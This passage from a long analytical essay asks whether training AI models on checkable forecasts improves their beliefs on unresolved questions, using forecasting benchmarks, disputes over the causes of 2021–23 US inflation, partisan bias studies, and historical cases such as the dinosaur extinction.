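Specialised AI forecasters, which usually combine several commercial models with search tools, do considerably better than the small models in these experiments. The main comparison with people is ForecastBench, a continuing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Half of its questions come from data series such as share prices, and half from prediction markets and forecasting sites. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that a system from Cassi AI ranked first among the AI entrants, and that this system and others from xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The p-value for Cassi's system was 0.41, and researchers usually reject the idea that two forecasters are equally accurate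 only when the p-value is below 0.05.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, objected in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters had made their forecasts once, in July 2024, working mostly alone and with little chance to update. AI systems had been improving for two years while the human score they were compared with stayed the same. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that its comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation that grows less reliable with time, and it planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

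Other contests, in which the humans compete live, also show that AI is now about as good as the best people on questions of this kind. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question in the summer 2026 round on Metaculus. That gap is far too small to be significant, and a year earlier the professionals had led by 20 points. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that on 5 September an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth.

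Market prices are a more serious complication. For each market question, ForecastBench shows entrants the market price from ten days before their forecasts are due, which is already a good forecast. Good Judgment points to an earlier finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, therefore compared 527 entrants with the price itself. Of these, 442 did significantly worse than if they had copied it. None did reliably better once Dominus allowed for the number of tests, since with 527 entrants a few will look good by luck. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest, and each would pass if it were the only one tested. (The superforecasters had seen the prices too.)

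Dominus also compared the Forecasting Research Institute's baseline models with and without the market price. On the benchmark's scale, always answering 50% scores 50 and copying the price scores about 71. The baseline models scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it. These are plain models without search tools, and better systems surely do more. The Hindustan Times article mentions an AI developer who turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, another prediction market, which is hard to do by copying prices. Still, much of the accuracy on these leaderboards comes from market prices, which have a good record because traders lose money when they are wrong. A forecaster asked about 2050 has no price with such a record to consult, and if someone opened a market on the question, its price would also be hard to check.

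### Weeks and months

The Forecasting Research Institute waits 50 days before ranking a system on the main leaderboard, and about ten days before giving it an early ranking based only on data questions. The questions in the Metaculus Cup had to resolve by September. The longest stated horizon in the training experiments is 90 days.

Training on past events removes the wait for outcomes, but it doesn't allow long-range forecasts. The events must happen after the model's training text ends and before the present, so no forecast can reach further ahead than the length of that window. GLM-4.5-Air was released in July 2025, and its training events ran to February 2026, about seven months later. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that the window is shrinking, because developers release models more often and train them on more recent text.

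People still ask AI forecasters long-range questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* asks one whether Americans will catch half as many respiratory infections by 2040. After five minutes of research, the forecaster gave a 7% chance and sensible reasons, such as the large number of viruses that cause colds, but nobody can yet say whether 7% was a good answer.

### Does the skill reach further?

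No published experiment has trained a model on questions that resolve within weeks and then scored it on forecasts decades ahead. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, written after conversations with people at the Forecasting Research Institute, lists long-range accuracy among the open problems. The existing tests are partial, and nearly all of them cover forecasts of days to months.

Training a model on short-term questions can leave almost no penalty for an error that ruins its long-range forecasts. Suppose an alliance has a 0.2% chance of collapsing in any given month, and a model puts the chance at 1%. On a question about next month, the error adds 0.008², or 0.000064, to the average Brier score. Over 25 years, or 300 months, the real chance of collapse is 1 − 0.998³⁰⁰, or about 45%, while the model's monthly figure implies 95%. On a question about that whole period, the same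 error adds about 0.25.

Defenders of the shared-reasoning argument can fairly reply that developers train on thousands of questions, and by the formula in the last section, it takes about 480 independent one-month questions to detect an error of that size. If the model overestimates every rare event in the same way, training can detect and correct the error. But if the error concerns only alliances, the training set would need hundreds of questions about alliances, and there aren't that many alliances.

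The results by forecast horizon are mixed. Ye and colleagues found that training on several dates for each event, rather than one, helped most with the longest forecasts. The gain was 0.072 for forecasts made more than 14 days ahead and 0.017 for those made within three days of the outcome. This is encouraging, but the model had trained on forecasts of every length, so the result does not test whether its skill extends to horizons absent from its training. *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?* (2026) reports a less encouraging pattern. An outcome-trained model with 30 billion parameters beat the general-purpose model GLM-5.3 on short horizons, by 56.4 points to 48.9, but lost on long ones, by 52.3 to 57.4. The two models differ in more than their training, so the reversal may have other causes.

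Simulated worlds offer another way to get distant outcomes quickly. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) uses Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in which computer players build rival empires. A language model reads a report on the state of the game and forecasts what will happen between 30 and 210 turns later. The average Brier score of nine leading models rises from 0.205 at the shortest horizon to 0.264 at the longest, which is worse than if they had answered 50% every time. Accuracy normally falls over longer horizons because the future becomes less predictable, but scoring worse than a constant 50% means that the models remained confident when they no longer had grounds to be.

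In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) asked the same game's forecasters for a range of values and compared the forecasters' accuracy with their general ability on other benchmarks. More capable models forecast better at 30 turns (rank correlation +0.67) but worse at 210 turns (−0.42).

To find out why, Merrill and colleagues gave models the early part of a simulated epidemic, in which cases grew exponentially until a public-health measure stopped them. More capable models again did worse. They were better at spotting the exponential growth and extended it further, so when it stopped, the top of their forecast range was much too high. When growth was linear before a similar crash, the more capable models did better, as usual.

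The pattern also appeared in real records of COVID-19, American house prices before 2006 and twelve hyperinflations. Merrill and colleagues chose those cases because the trend broke, so the sample is biased. They avoided this problem with measles by using every American season from 1928 to 1962 with adequate records, 1,339 series in all. Greater ability was associated with better measles forecasts two weeks ahead (+0.64) but worse ones 20 weeks ahead (−0.41). There was no such reversal for influenza, which grows less explosively.

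This is a problem for the shared-reasoning argument, according to which greater general ability should bring better beliefs everywhere, especially because the models often had the knowledge they needed. When asked directly about the hyperinflations, they recognised the crisis in 46 of 48 cases, but telling them what the numbers represented did not improve the pattern. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform might stabilise Brazilian prices, but it still extrapolated the trend, and its forecast was about seven million times too high. Telling the models which country their COVID-19 figures came from did reverse the result, though they may have partly recalled the epidemic.

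Long-range forecasts may still be correctable. Merrill and colleagues tested general-purpose models, and someone could train a model on the same series. But the usual reward would probably not correct the problem. All three training experiments above reward probabilities on a fixed list of answers. Suppose the question is whether weekly cases will exceed 8,000, and the true figure is 5,000. A model that predicts 10,000 and one that predicts 10 million can receive the same penalty, because a Brier score can't exceed 1. Merrill and colleagues' measure adds up the Brier score over every possible threshold, so the second model's penalty is far larger. On yes-or-no questions about the same game worlds, by contrast, more capable models looked better at long horizons.

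Forecasting skill can also fail to transfer between similar kinds of question. According to Astral Codex Ten, when the Forecasting Research Institute tested an earlier generation of AI forecasters, they did significantly worse on conditional questions (how likely is a market crash *if* the Democrats win?) than on ordinary ones. Forecasters skilled in other subjects have also underestimated AI progress year after year. In summer 2026, for example, leading human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics that year, and it did. That result would prove little without the other underestimates.

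### Models that stop at a date

A model trained only on text published by the end of 1930 would make the missing experiment possible. Developers could train it further on questions from 1931 that resolved within weeks, then ask it about 1955 and score the answers immediately. The AI safety researcher Owain Evans proposed roughly this kind of test in *Vintage Large Language Models*, using the example of a model trained on data up to 2019 that forecasts the years to 2024.

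In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) present one such model, with 13 billion parameters, trained on text from before 1931. They gave it nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events and measured the probability it assigned to the words of each one. The probabilities fell for events after 1930, most steeply for those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

How much a text surprises a model is a poor substitute for a forecasting score, because a sentence about a television broadcast contains unfamiliar words as well as an unforeseen event. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) compares several of these models on text from before and after their cutoffs, and the 1930 model needs 41% more bits to encode the later text. But Llama-3.1-8B, an ordinary modern model with a 2023 cutoff, needs 42% more, although its "future" covers only a few years, so the measure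 doesn't mainly reflect distance in time. Levine and colleagues intend to build proper tests of how forecasts get worse as the horizon lengthens. They will have to keep out later knowledge, which can be hidden in texts that seem old enough. The Decoder's *here is what an llm that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* gives the example of a 1925 book whose 1960 edition has an updated preface.

### Consistency where there is no outcome

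Researchers can also check whether a model's long-range forecasts contradict one another, without waiting for the outcomes. If a model gives a 60% chance that an alliance will survive to 2050 and a 60% chance that it won't, at least one of the figures is wrong. One way to measure the inconsistency is to treat the probabilities as prices and calculate the guaranteed loss. A forecaster who pays 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the alliance survives, and 60 cents for one worth $1 if it doesn't, spends $1.20 and gets back $1, losing 20 cents whatever happens. Other checks use conditional probabilities. For instance, the chance that two things both happen must equal the chance of the first times the chance of the second given the first.

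*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) applies ten such checks to a range of models, with 500 sets of related questions for each. Results on some checks, especially those on conditional probabilities, correlate strongly with Brier scores on questions that have resolved. The paper therefore proposes using consistency to compare forecasters on long-range questions that have no outcome yet.

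*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) comes closest to testing how short-range training affects longer-range forecasts. It presents OpenForecaster, a model trained on the outcomes of news events, and tests its consistency on questions running to 2028. The model improved on most of the checks but got worse on negation, which compares an event's probability with that of its opposite. So training on short-range outcomes mostly improved longer-range answers, which is some support for the shared-reasoning argument.

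But consistency is much easier to achieve than accuracy. A model passes the negation check if it gives the alliance a 90% chance of surviving and a 10% chance of collapsing, or the reverse. The correlation between consistency and Brier scores also comes from questions that resolved soon, where careful models tend to be well informed. A careful model could apply a mistaken theory with perfect consistency to questions about events decades away.

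### From mathematics to open-ended answers

Forecasts eventually resolve, but much of what people ask an AI for never does, such as an explanation of a historical event or advice on a strategy. For these, developers rely on stand-in graders. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested how far training on checkable answers carries over to such requests.

The researchers started from Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model with four billion parameters, and trained eight versions of it, each on 5,000 prompts. The prompts were competition mathematics, questions from many subjects with known answers, ordinary chat requests, or mixtures of these. The reward came from either a check against the known answer or a reward model, a network trained to predict which answers people prefer. They tested every version on mathematics, science, code, and two benchmarks of open-ended conversation.

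One of these is Arena-Hard, where a judge model compares each answer with one from GPT-4 and the score is the percentage of wins. The model scored 26.5 before training and 64.2 after training on mathematics alone, with rewards only for correct final answers. Training it to imitate worked solutions instead left the score at 25.5. At first glance, this matches the prediction of the shared-reasoning argument, because correcting the model in a subject with an answer key made it better at tasks without one.

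However, the improvement was in the judge's ratings of the answers. When Yin and colleagues had a second judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, grade the mathematics-trained model, the model scored 32.8. They did not have this judge grade the untrained model, so the size of the gain on its scale is unknown. The first judge rated the model above GPT-4 nearly two times in three, while the second rated it below GPT-4 about as often. Two competent graders with an answer key would give the same mark. Both judges ranked the chat-trained model first, so their preferences overlap, which may reflect the quality of the answers or a shared preference for a certain style.

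A judge model grades an essay on the causes of a war using the essay's text and its own existing beliefs about the war. It can catch a wrong date or a contradiction. If the essay's main claim repeats a mistake found in most books on the subject, the judge will probably share the mistake and approve. Training the essay-writing model on mathematics could earn its essay a higher mark by making it clearer, better organised and more responsive to the question, without making its claim about the war any more likely to be true. A rise in approval is therefore evidence that something has transferred from the mathematical training, but on questions with no verdict it can't show that the model's beliefs have become more accurate.

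Training also transferred from chat to mathematics. A version trained only on chat requests, with rewards from the preference model and no answer key, rose from 71.6 to 79.2 on a standard mathematics test, nearly matching the 79.8 reached by the version trained on mathematics. Just a thousand chat prompts produced most of the gain. A four-billion-parameter model does not learn much mathematics from a thousand conversations, so the most likely explanation is that training drew out ability the model had already acquired from its original training text. Training could similarly make the model better at expressing whatever it had learned from that text about wars and recessions, including the parts that are wrong.

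## What caused the inflation of 2021 to 2023

Economists who wrote about US prices in 2021 usually predicted how high inflation would go and explained why it was rising, using the same data for both. They could check their predictions against official statistics every month, but economists still argue over the explanations. MIRI's side of the debate chose macroeconomics as its example of a subject that good general reasoning can master, so the episode is a fair test of the shared-reasoning argument.

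### How high inflation went

The US economy lost 23 million jobs at the start of the pandemic. The government increased spending sharply, and the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, kept interest rates near zero for almost two years (Leith 2023, *What caused the high inflation during the COVID-19 period?*). Three relief packages between March 2020 and March 2021 came to about $5 trillion.

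In March 2021 the median Fed policymaker expected prices to rise by 2.4% that year, but they rose by more than 5%. By June 2022 consumer prices were 9.1% higher than a year earlier, and by June 2023 the annual rate had fallen to 3.0%.

Wrong beliefs about the level of inflation lasted less than a year. Many forecasters who had expected low inflation called the first increases temporary, which let them defend their forecasts for a few months. By the end of 2021 the Fed had stopped using the word "transitory", and in March 2022 it began to raise interest rates.

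### Supply and demand

Much of the argument about causes starts from *What caused the U.S. pandemic-era inflation?* (2023), by Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Fed, and Olivier Blanchard, a former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund. Many forecasters had expected the relief packages to raise inflation mainly through the labour market, as employers competed for scarce workers and passed the cost of higher wages on to customers. Optimists thought this effect would be small, while pessimists thought it could be large and that people might come to expect high inflation and so help to cause it.

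Bernanke and Blanchard estimated a small model in which prices, wages and expected inflation all affect one another. They found that most of the surge in inflation came from price increases that wages couldn't explain, such as those caused by jumps in commodity prices and shortages of particular goods. The tight labour market contributed less, but its effects lasted longer.

When assessing who had been right, Bernanke and Blanchard wrote "Each view was partly right" on one set of slides and "Both views were partly wrong" in the same line of another set, for a Paris conference in June 2023.

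Dao, Mishra and Leigh (2024), in *Inflation's Rise and Fall*, reached a similar conclusion for 21 economies. They separated underlying inflation from the shocks that pushed headline inflation away from it, and attributed the surge largely to energy and supply problems rather than overheating. But Giannone and Primiceri (2024), in *The Drivers of Post-Pandemic Inflation*, concluded that unexpectedly strong demand was the main cause in both the euro area and the United States.

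The answers differ so much partly because of the method. Many of these studies use a vector autoregression, a set of equations that predicts each variable from the recent values of all of them. Researchers treat whatever the equations fail to predict as a shock and need some theory to label it. They usually call it a demand shock if output and prices both rise unexpectedly, and a supply shock if prices rise while output falls.

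The labels also depend on what the model implies would have happened without any shocks. If inflation is 8%, shocks have to explain six percentage points when the model puts the no-shock rate at 2%, but only four when it puts that rate at 4%. Bergholt, Canova and colleagues (2025) found in *What Drives the Recent Surge in Inflation?* that standard models estimate this baseline so imprecisely that the division into causes becomes "whimsical". When they added an assumption that steadies the baseline, demand came out clearly as the main driver. That is a reasonable fix, but the result then depends partly on an assumption they chose before looking at the data.

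Some of the disagreement is about how to label the same events. In the working-paper version of their study, Bernanke and Blanchard say that the jump in commodity prices reflected strong demand. A household that spends its relief cheque on petrol helps push up the oil price, and one economist may count the result as an energy shock while another counts it as demand. Lorenzoni (2025), in *What Caused U.S. Postpandemic Inflation?*, extended Bernanke and Blanchard's model so that fiscal policy could affect supply chains, and attributed 2.4 percentage points of inflation to fiscal policy.

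Supply and demand also interact. Liberty Street Economics (2022), the New York Fed's blog, attributed about 60% of the inflation in its model to demand and most of the rest to supply. The separate contributions added up to 10.5%, more than the model's total inflation of 9.18%, because shortages made extra demand more inflationary. When causes multiply each other's effects, there may be no single correct way to divide the total between them.

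A defender of the belief–value asymmetry could therefore say, with some truth, that reality has failed to settle the question because it is badly posed. But before the next recession, a government needs to know how much lower inflation would have been if the 2021 package had been half as large. That question is clear and has a definite answer, yet the economists' accounts imply quite different answers.

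### The missing unemployment

A prediction by Lawrence Summers seemed likely to settle what had caused the inflation. Summers, a former Treasury secretary who had warned early on that the relief spending would cause inflation, said in June 2022 that containing it would take about five years of 6% unemployment, two years of 7.5% or one year of 10%. Over the next twelve months inflation fell by two thirds, and unemployment was 3.6% at both the start and the end of that period.

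Within about a year, everyone could see that the prediction was wrong. The two camps drew different lessons from the error.

People who had blamed supply shocks said that the shocks had faded. Oil cost more than $100 a barrel for most of the period from March to July 2022, according to the NBER's *Unpacking the Causes of Pandemic-Era Inflation in the US*. It then became cheaper, and factories and ports caught up with their orders. In their view, there had never been much excess demand, so inflation could fall without a rise in unemployment.

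People who had blamed demand pointed out that the Fed had raised its interest rate from near zero to more than 5% over roughly the same period. They argued that when firms are working at capacity, a fall in demand mostly reduces prices and job vacancies, and few people lose their jobs. They added that the Fed's firmness had stopped people from expecting high inflation to continue.

Either account explains the fall in inflation, because the central bank tightened policy while supply recovered, and nobody can rerun 2022 with only one of those changes. The failed prediction did refute an estimate of how much unemployment it takes to lower inflation by a given amount. But someone who holds the demand theory can revise that estimate and keep the theory.

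Changing the number may be the right response to the evidence, and a theory that needs revising after every episode should gradually lose support. But US inflation had not been this high for about forty years, so a theory may need revising only once in an economist's whole career.

### Two theories that predict the same data

Sargent (1976), in *The Observational Equivalence of Natural and Unnatural Rate Theories of Macroeconomics*, showed that more data sometimes can't reveal which of two theories is better. Observationally equivalent theories predict exactly the same data, so no data of that kind can favour either.

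Sargent's example concerned a dispute over monetary policy. According to one theory, only *unexpected* changes in the money supply affect output, because people adjust their prices in advance for changes they expect. According to the other, all changes in the money supply matter. Let *y* be output relative to its trend and *m* the growth of money. A simple version of the first theory is

Model 1: *y* = *b*(*m* − expected *m*) + *c* · *y*(last),

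where *y*(last) is output in the previous period. Suppose the central bank follows the rule

*m* = *g* · *y*(last) + noise,

and people know the rule. They can't predict the noise, so expected *m* is *g* · *y*(last). Substituting that into Model 1 gives

*y* = *b* · *m* + (*c* − *bg*) · *y*(last).

The expectation has disappeared, leaving an equation in which all money affects output. This equation has the same form as the second theory, Model 2. If *b* = 0.5, *c* = 0.9 and *g* = 0.4, the coefficient on last period's output is 0.9 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7, so a Model 2 with coefficients of 0.5 and 0.7 fits the data equally well.

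For example, suppose output was 2% above trend last period and money now grows by 1%. People expected growth of 0.4 × 2 = 0.8%, so the surprise is 0.2%. Model 1 predicts output of 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.9% above trend. Model 2 predicts 0.5 × 1 + 0.7 × 2 = 1.9%. Their predictions will match in every period as long as the rule lasts.

Models 1 and 2 still have opposite implications for central bank policy. Under Model 2, a bank that set *g* to −1.4 would cancel the effect of last period's output on this period's, because 0.5 × (−1.4) + 0.7 = 0. Under Model 1, the same policy would have no effect on output, because people would anticipate it.

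Only a change in the bank's rule can distinguish the two models. If the bank stops responding to output (*g* = 0), the coefficient on last period's output rises to 0.9 under Model 1 but stays at 0.7 under Model 2. In the example above, Model 1 now predicts 2.3%, while Model 2 still predicts 1.9%.

Suppose a neural network learns to predict output from decades of data, all from the period when the central bank followed the first rule. It will find the coefficients 0.5 and 0.7 and reach the lowest possible loss. Both theories give the same predictions for this period, so gradient descent can't push the network towards either. More data from the same period will only make the estimate of 0.7 more precise. If Model 1 is true, the network's forecasts will fail as soon as the central bank changes its rule, which is when people would most want to rely on them.

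Economists have looked for ways around this. Bennett McCallum argued against Sargent's conclusion in *On the observational inequivalence of classical and Keynesian models* (1979), and Sargent replied in the same journal. In *Identifying the Monetary Transmission Mechanism Using Structural Breaks* (2003), Beyer and Farmer proposed using past breaks in the economy's behaviour in place of an experiment. Economists could also use other kinds of data, such as surveys of what firms expected at the time.

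These are good reasons to think that a sufficiently capable mind could do better than the network. It could notice that both theories fit, keep both in mind, and look for evidence that would distinguish them. This supports the claim about minds, but it supports the claim about training only if developers' training tasks reward the model for doing this, and a task that scores forecasts made under a single rule doesn't reward it.

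The dispute over 2021 is less extreme than Sargent's example, because the supply and demand accounts make different predictions about some things, and more detailed data may yet favour one of them. But Bergholt and colleagues' result has the same practical consequence. If the data fit several ways of dividing the blame between supply and demand about equally well, something other than the data has to determine which one a person believes.

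### Economists' politics

Political leanings are an obvious candidate. In *Political Language in Economics*, Jelveh, Kogut and Naidu (2024) used records of campaign donations and petition signatures to label some American economists as left- or right-leaning. They then trained a program to predict these labels from phrases in the economists' academic papers. Given one left-leaning and one right-leaning economist who were not in its training data, the best version correctly identified which was which 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

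Next they compared 237 published estimates of quantities that matter for policy, such as the effect of a minimum wage on employment, with the predicted politics of the economists who produced them. Economists whose writing looked conservative tended to report estimates that support less government intervention.

Tax research gives an idea of the size of the effect. Under a standard formula, the best top tax rate is 1/(1 + 1.5ε), where ε measures how strongly high earners' reported income responds to tax. The predicted ε is about 0.20 for the most left-wing researchers on this topic and about 0.44 for the most right-wing, which gives recommended rates of 77% and 60%.

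Jelveh and colleagues also checked estimates with no bearing on policy and found no correlation with politics, so their method alone is less likely to have produced the pattern. But politics and the topic of each estimate together explained only about 9% of the variation in how the estimates ranked. When the researchers used only economists whose donations or petitions they could observe directly, the correlation was positive but too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

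The correlation also doesn't prove that politics distorts research. An economist who keeps finding that taxes do great damage might become more conservative as a result. The evidence would then be changing the economist's politics, which is almost the reverse of the usual worry. Jelveh and colleagues say they can't establish which way the influence runs.

In *Who said or what said?*, Javdani and Chang (2023) asked 2,425 economists in 19 countries whether they agreed with statements by prominent economists, and randomly varied the named source. Economists agreed less with the same statement when it was attributed to someone outside the mainstream or to no one. Some deference to a respected colleague is sensible when a claim is hard to check, but it can also let a wrong opinion last as long as its author's reputation.

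### Paying people to be accurate

If people let politics shape their factual beliefs because being wrong has no consequences for them, then penalizing mistakes should make those beliefs more accurate. Several experiments with ordinary Americans have tested this.

Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015), in *You Cannot be Serious*, surveyed Americans in 2004 and 2008 about economic facts such as the unemployment rate and the federal debt. A random subset was paid $1 (in 2004) or $2 (in 2008) for each correct answer. They measured bias as the percentage of answers that were wrong in a way that flattered the respondent's party, minus the percentage that were wrong in an unflattering way. Payment reduced this bias from 11.5 percentage points to 6.1.

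In 2008, a third group received no money for correct answers but read a message saying that accuracy was really important. Bias was 3.4 points in that group, 3.8 in the paid group and 9.9 in the group that received neither. These differences are fairly imprecise, but if the message works about as well as money, many people must already have had a better answer available than the one they would otherwise have given. Without payment or the message, the people who knew most about politics were the most biased.

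*Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (Bullock, Gerber and colleagues, 2015) reports two experiments that rewarded correct answers, the first with a better chance of winning a prize and the second with small payments. In each, the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers shrank by more than half. When respondents in the second experiment could also earn a smaller sum by saying they didn't know, the gap shrank by about 80%. Much of the apparent disagreement had come from people guessing in their party's favour.

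Those questions were about the present and recent past, but *When Talk Isn't Cheap* (Rholes and Wabitsch, 2026) asked people to forecast inflation over the next year. It collected about 2,000 forecasts, half in September 2024 and half in March 2025, before and after a change of president. The study promised some participants a fixed $4 a year later and others up to $10 depending on the accuracy of their forecasts.

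Without payment for accuracy, Democrats in March 2025 expected inflation of 14.9% on average, while Republicans expected prices to fall by 1.6%. In September 2024, under a Democratic president, Republicans had expected higher inflation than Democrats did. Payment for accuracy changed the March averages to 6.3% for Democrats and −0.6% for Republicans. Across the whole range of answers, payment closed about 75% of the gap between the parties in September and 66% in March.

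No participant had seen the outcome when answering, so the prospect of a check was enough to change the forecasts. This is encouraging for beliefs that will eventually be checked. But the effect can be smaller. Rholes and Wabitsch mention an earlier study of politically charged facts in which payment closed only a third of the gap.

They also cite surveys on the *causes* of inflation, in which Republicans more often blame government spending and Democrats more often blame corporate greed. A researcher can't use the same method there, because she would need to know the right answer to decide whom to pay. She could pay people for agreeing with a panel of economists, but that would reward them for guessing what economists think.

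### Rational irrationality

In *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007), the economist Bryan Caplan proposes a theory of why such beliefs persist. He argues that people get satisfaction from some beliefs, for instance because the beliefs flatter their group or fit their picture of the world. They indulge in these beliefs more when being wrong harms them less, much as shoppers buy more of something when its price falls. Caplan calls this "rational irrationality".

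A shopkeeper who misjudges her own costs loses money, but a voter who misjudges the effects of foreign trade loses almost nothing. If a bad trade policy would cost him $1,000 and his vote has a one in ten million chance of deciding the election, his mistake costs him a hundredth of a cent on average. Millions of voters making the same mistake could still do a lot of damage.

The payment experiments fit the prediction that people show less bias when they have more to lose from it. They also suggest the objection that many participants may never have held the biased beliefs. Someone who gives their party's answer when unpaid but the correct answer for two dollars may only have been expressing support for the party.

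Another objection is that people can't choose what to believe. To avoid error only where it would harm them, they would seemingly need to know the truth already. Caplan's theory can still hold if people merely try less hard when an error would do them little harm, and stop looking once they reach an answer they like. But then laziness and one-sided sources of information might explain the errors just as well, without any preference for being wrong.

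Caplan's evidence also has a weakness, because he identified the public's mistakes largely by comparing its opinions with those of economists. He adjusted statistically for ideology, but if economists' estimates vary with their politics, their opinions are a less reliable standard on the questions where voters disagree most.

The part of the theory about the consequences of being wrong applies to language models, though the part about satisfaction doesn't obviously apply, since models have no political party to support. If no training task depends on what caused the inflation of 2021, a false belief about it won't hurt a model's performance in training.

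### What a language model learns from the dispute

Jelveh and colleagues found that phrases in an economics paper partly reveal its author's politics, which correlate with the size of the paper's estimates. This suggests that a model is likely to learn that connection instead, since it helps the model predict a paper's results slightly better from the opening pages. The model can correctly continue one paper with a supply explanation and the next with a demand explanation, and have a low loss on both.

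When a user asks the same model what caused the inflation, it has to give a single answer, and stand-in graders influence which one it gives. A careful grader will probably prefer an answer that mentions both causes and states the uncertainty. That is the best answer currently available, but the grader would prefer it even if the model had learned nothing about how much each cause mattered.

Past episodes are a poor test of a model's economic reasoning because models have memorized them. *Total Recall?* (Crane, Karra and Soto, 2025) found that language models could reproduce some recent US economic statistics very accurately, though they were less accurate for earlier periods and sometimes blended the first published figures with later revisions. *The Memorization Problem* (Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, 2025) found that instructing a model to ignore everything after a certain date didn't stop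 it from using what it had memorized. A current model asked to play an economist in June 2022 could therefore do better than Summers just by using memorized information about what happened next.

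## Two historical claims, one settled by traces and one about what did not happen

A model can memorize what happened in the past, but not what would have happened if events had gone differently, because nobody has a record of that. Two historical claims show how much this matters. Scientists agree far more about whether an asteroid impact ended the age of the dinosaurs than historians do about whether Japan would have surrendered in 1945 without the atomic bombs. Yet the impact happened some 800,000 times as long ago and no human saw it, while several of the men who decided on the surrender lived to answer questions about it.

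### The asteroid

Before 1980, scientists had attributed the dinosaurs' extinction to causes including disease, climate change, volcanoes and an asteroid. *Extraterrestrial Cause for the Cretaceous-Tertiary Extinction* (Alvarez et al., 1980) reported that the thin layer of rock marking the end of the Cretaceous period contained about ten parts per billion of the metal iridium, against a normal level of about 0.3. Earth's mantle and asteroids both contain more iridium than the crust does, so the plausible sources were volcanoes and an impact.

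The philosopher Cleland (2002), in *Methodological and Epistemic Differences between Historical Science and Experimental Science*, describes what followed. In 1984 geologists reported large deposits of shocked quartz, a form of the mineral altered by extreme pressure, in the same layer. Volcanoes turned out not to produce shocked quartz. On Earth it occurs only in asteroid craters and at the sites of nuclear explosions, which settled the question for most geologists. They then searched for a crater of the right size and age, and eventually found Chicxulub, which overlaps Mexico's Yucatán peninsula. The crater supported the hypothesis, but the hypothesis had not depended on finding it, because geologists generally accepted that the movement of Earth's crust might have destroyed it, especially if the asteroid had landed in deep ocean.

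Palaeontologists took longer to accept that the asteroid impact had killed the dinosaurs, because the fossil record was too coarse to distinguish extinctions within a few years from extinctions spread over 10,000 or even 500,000 years. In 1990 Peter Ward published a detailed study of ammonites, shelled sea animals that left far more fossils than dinosaurs did. The study helped convince his colleagues that the extinctions had been rapid and worldwide.

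The remaining dispute is over how much of the extinction the impact caused by itself. Some groups of animals disappear from the fossil record before the iridium layer, and the enormous eruptions in India that formed the Deccan Traps may have contributed. The philosophers Forber and Griffith concluded in 2011 that the data could not yet rule out a contribution from the eruptions. The open question is whether the asteroid would have killed the dinosaurs without them, which is about what would have happened rather than what did.

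### How much evidence the past leaves behind

Cleland uses the case to defend historical science against the charge that it can't test its theories. When a baseball breaks a window, pieces of glass scatter over the floor and the lawn. An investigator doesn't need all of them to work out what happened, because many different handfuls would be enough. A criminal who wants to leave no evidence has to remove every footprint, fingerprint and flake of skin separately. An event usually has many separate effects, and a few of them are enough to identify it, but there are seldom many separate sets of earlier conditions that would each be enough to produce it. The philosopher David Lewis named this difference the asymmetry of overdetermination.

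The traces have to be independent for this to work. Suppose someone starts with odds of 1 to 100 on an impact and learns of three discoveries, each ten times as likely if there was an impact as if there wasn't. If the discoveries are independent, each one multiplies the odds by 10, which brings them to 10 to 1. If all three are the same discovery reported by different people, the odds only reach 1 to 10.

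Cleland adds that experiments don't always settle a question either. In 1976 the Viking landers on Mars added nutrients to soil and detected the gas that microbes would give off, but a second dose produced no new burst of gas, and the landers later stopped transmitting. Most scientists concluded that the soil's chemistry had produced the gas, but two of the original investigators still insisted decades later that they had found life.

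Derek Turner, another philosopher, replied in *Local Underdetermination in Historical Science* (2005) that Cleland's optimism doesn't follow from Lewis's asymmetry. An event may leave enough traces to identify it, but people may be unable to find or read them. Many traces also disappear. For example, a ball released anywhere on the rim of a bowl comes to rest at the bottom, and its final position doesn't show where it started.

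Turner's example was the colour of dinosaurs, which he thought we would probably never know. He was wrong. At about the same time, Jakob Vinther, a graduate student working on squid ink, thought to look in fossils for melanosomes, tiny pigment-bearing structures whose shape is related to colour. According to The Scientist, people thought he was acting on a whim. By 2010 palaeontologists could say that a small dinosaur called *Sinosauropteryx* probably had reddish-brown stripes on its tail.

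In *A second look at the colors of the dinosaurs* (2015), Turner concedes that he lost the bet but maintains his argument. He points out that nobody will ever know exactly how many tyrannosaurs were alive when the asteroid hit, because so few animals become fossils. We have to find out case by case how much information survives, and one surprising success doesn't show that most questions about the past can be answered from the traces left behind.

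This seems right, and it helps to separate what a more capable mind could find out from what no mind could. Scientists had known of fossil feathers since 1861, so a cleverer observer might have worked out some of their colours a century earlier. That observer still could not have counted the tyrannosaurs if the fossils contained no information about their number.

### Would Japan have surrendered?

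The United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945. On 9 August the Soviet Union entered the war against Japan and the Americans bombed Nagasaki. On 15 August the emperor announced Japan's surrender. The atomic bombings and the Soviet entry are both possible causes of the surrender, and they came at about the same time, as the rise in interest rates and the recovery of supply did in 2022.

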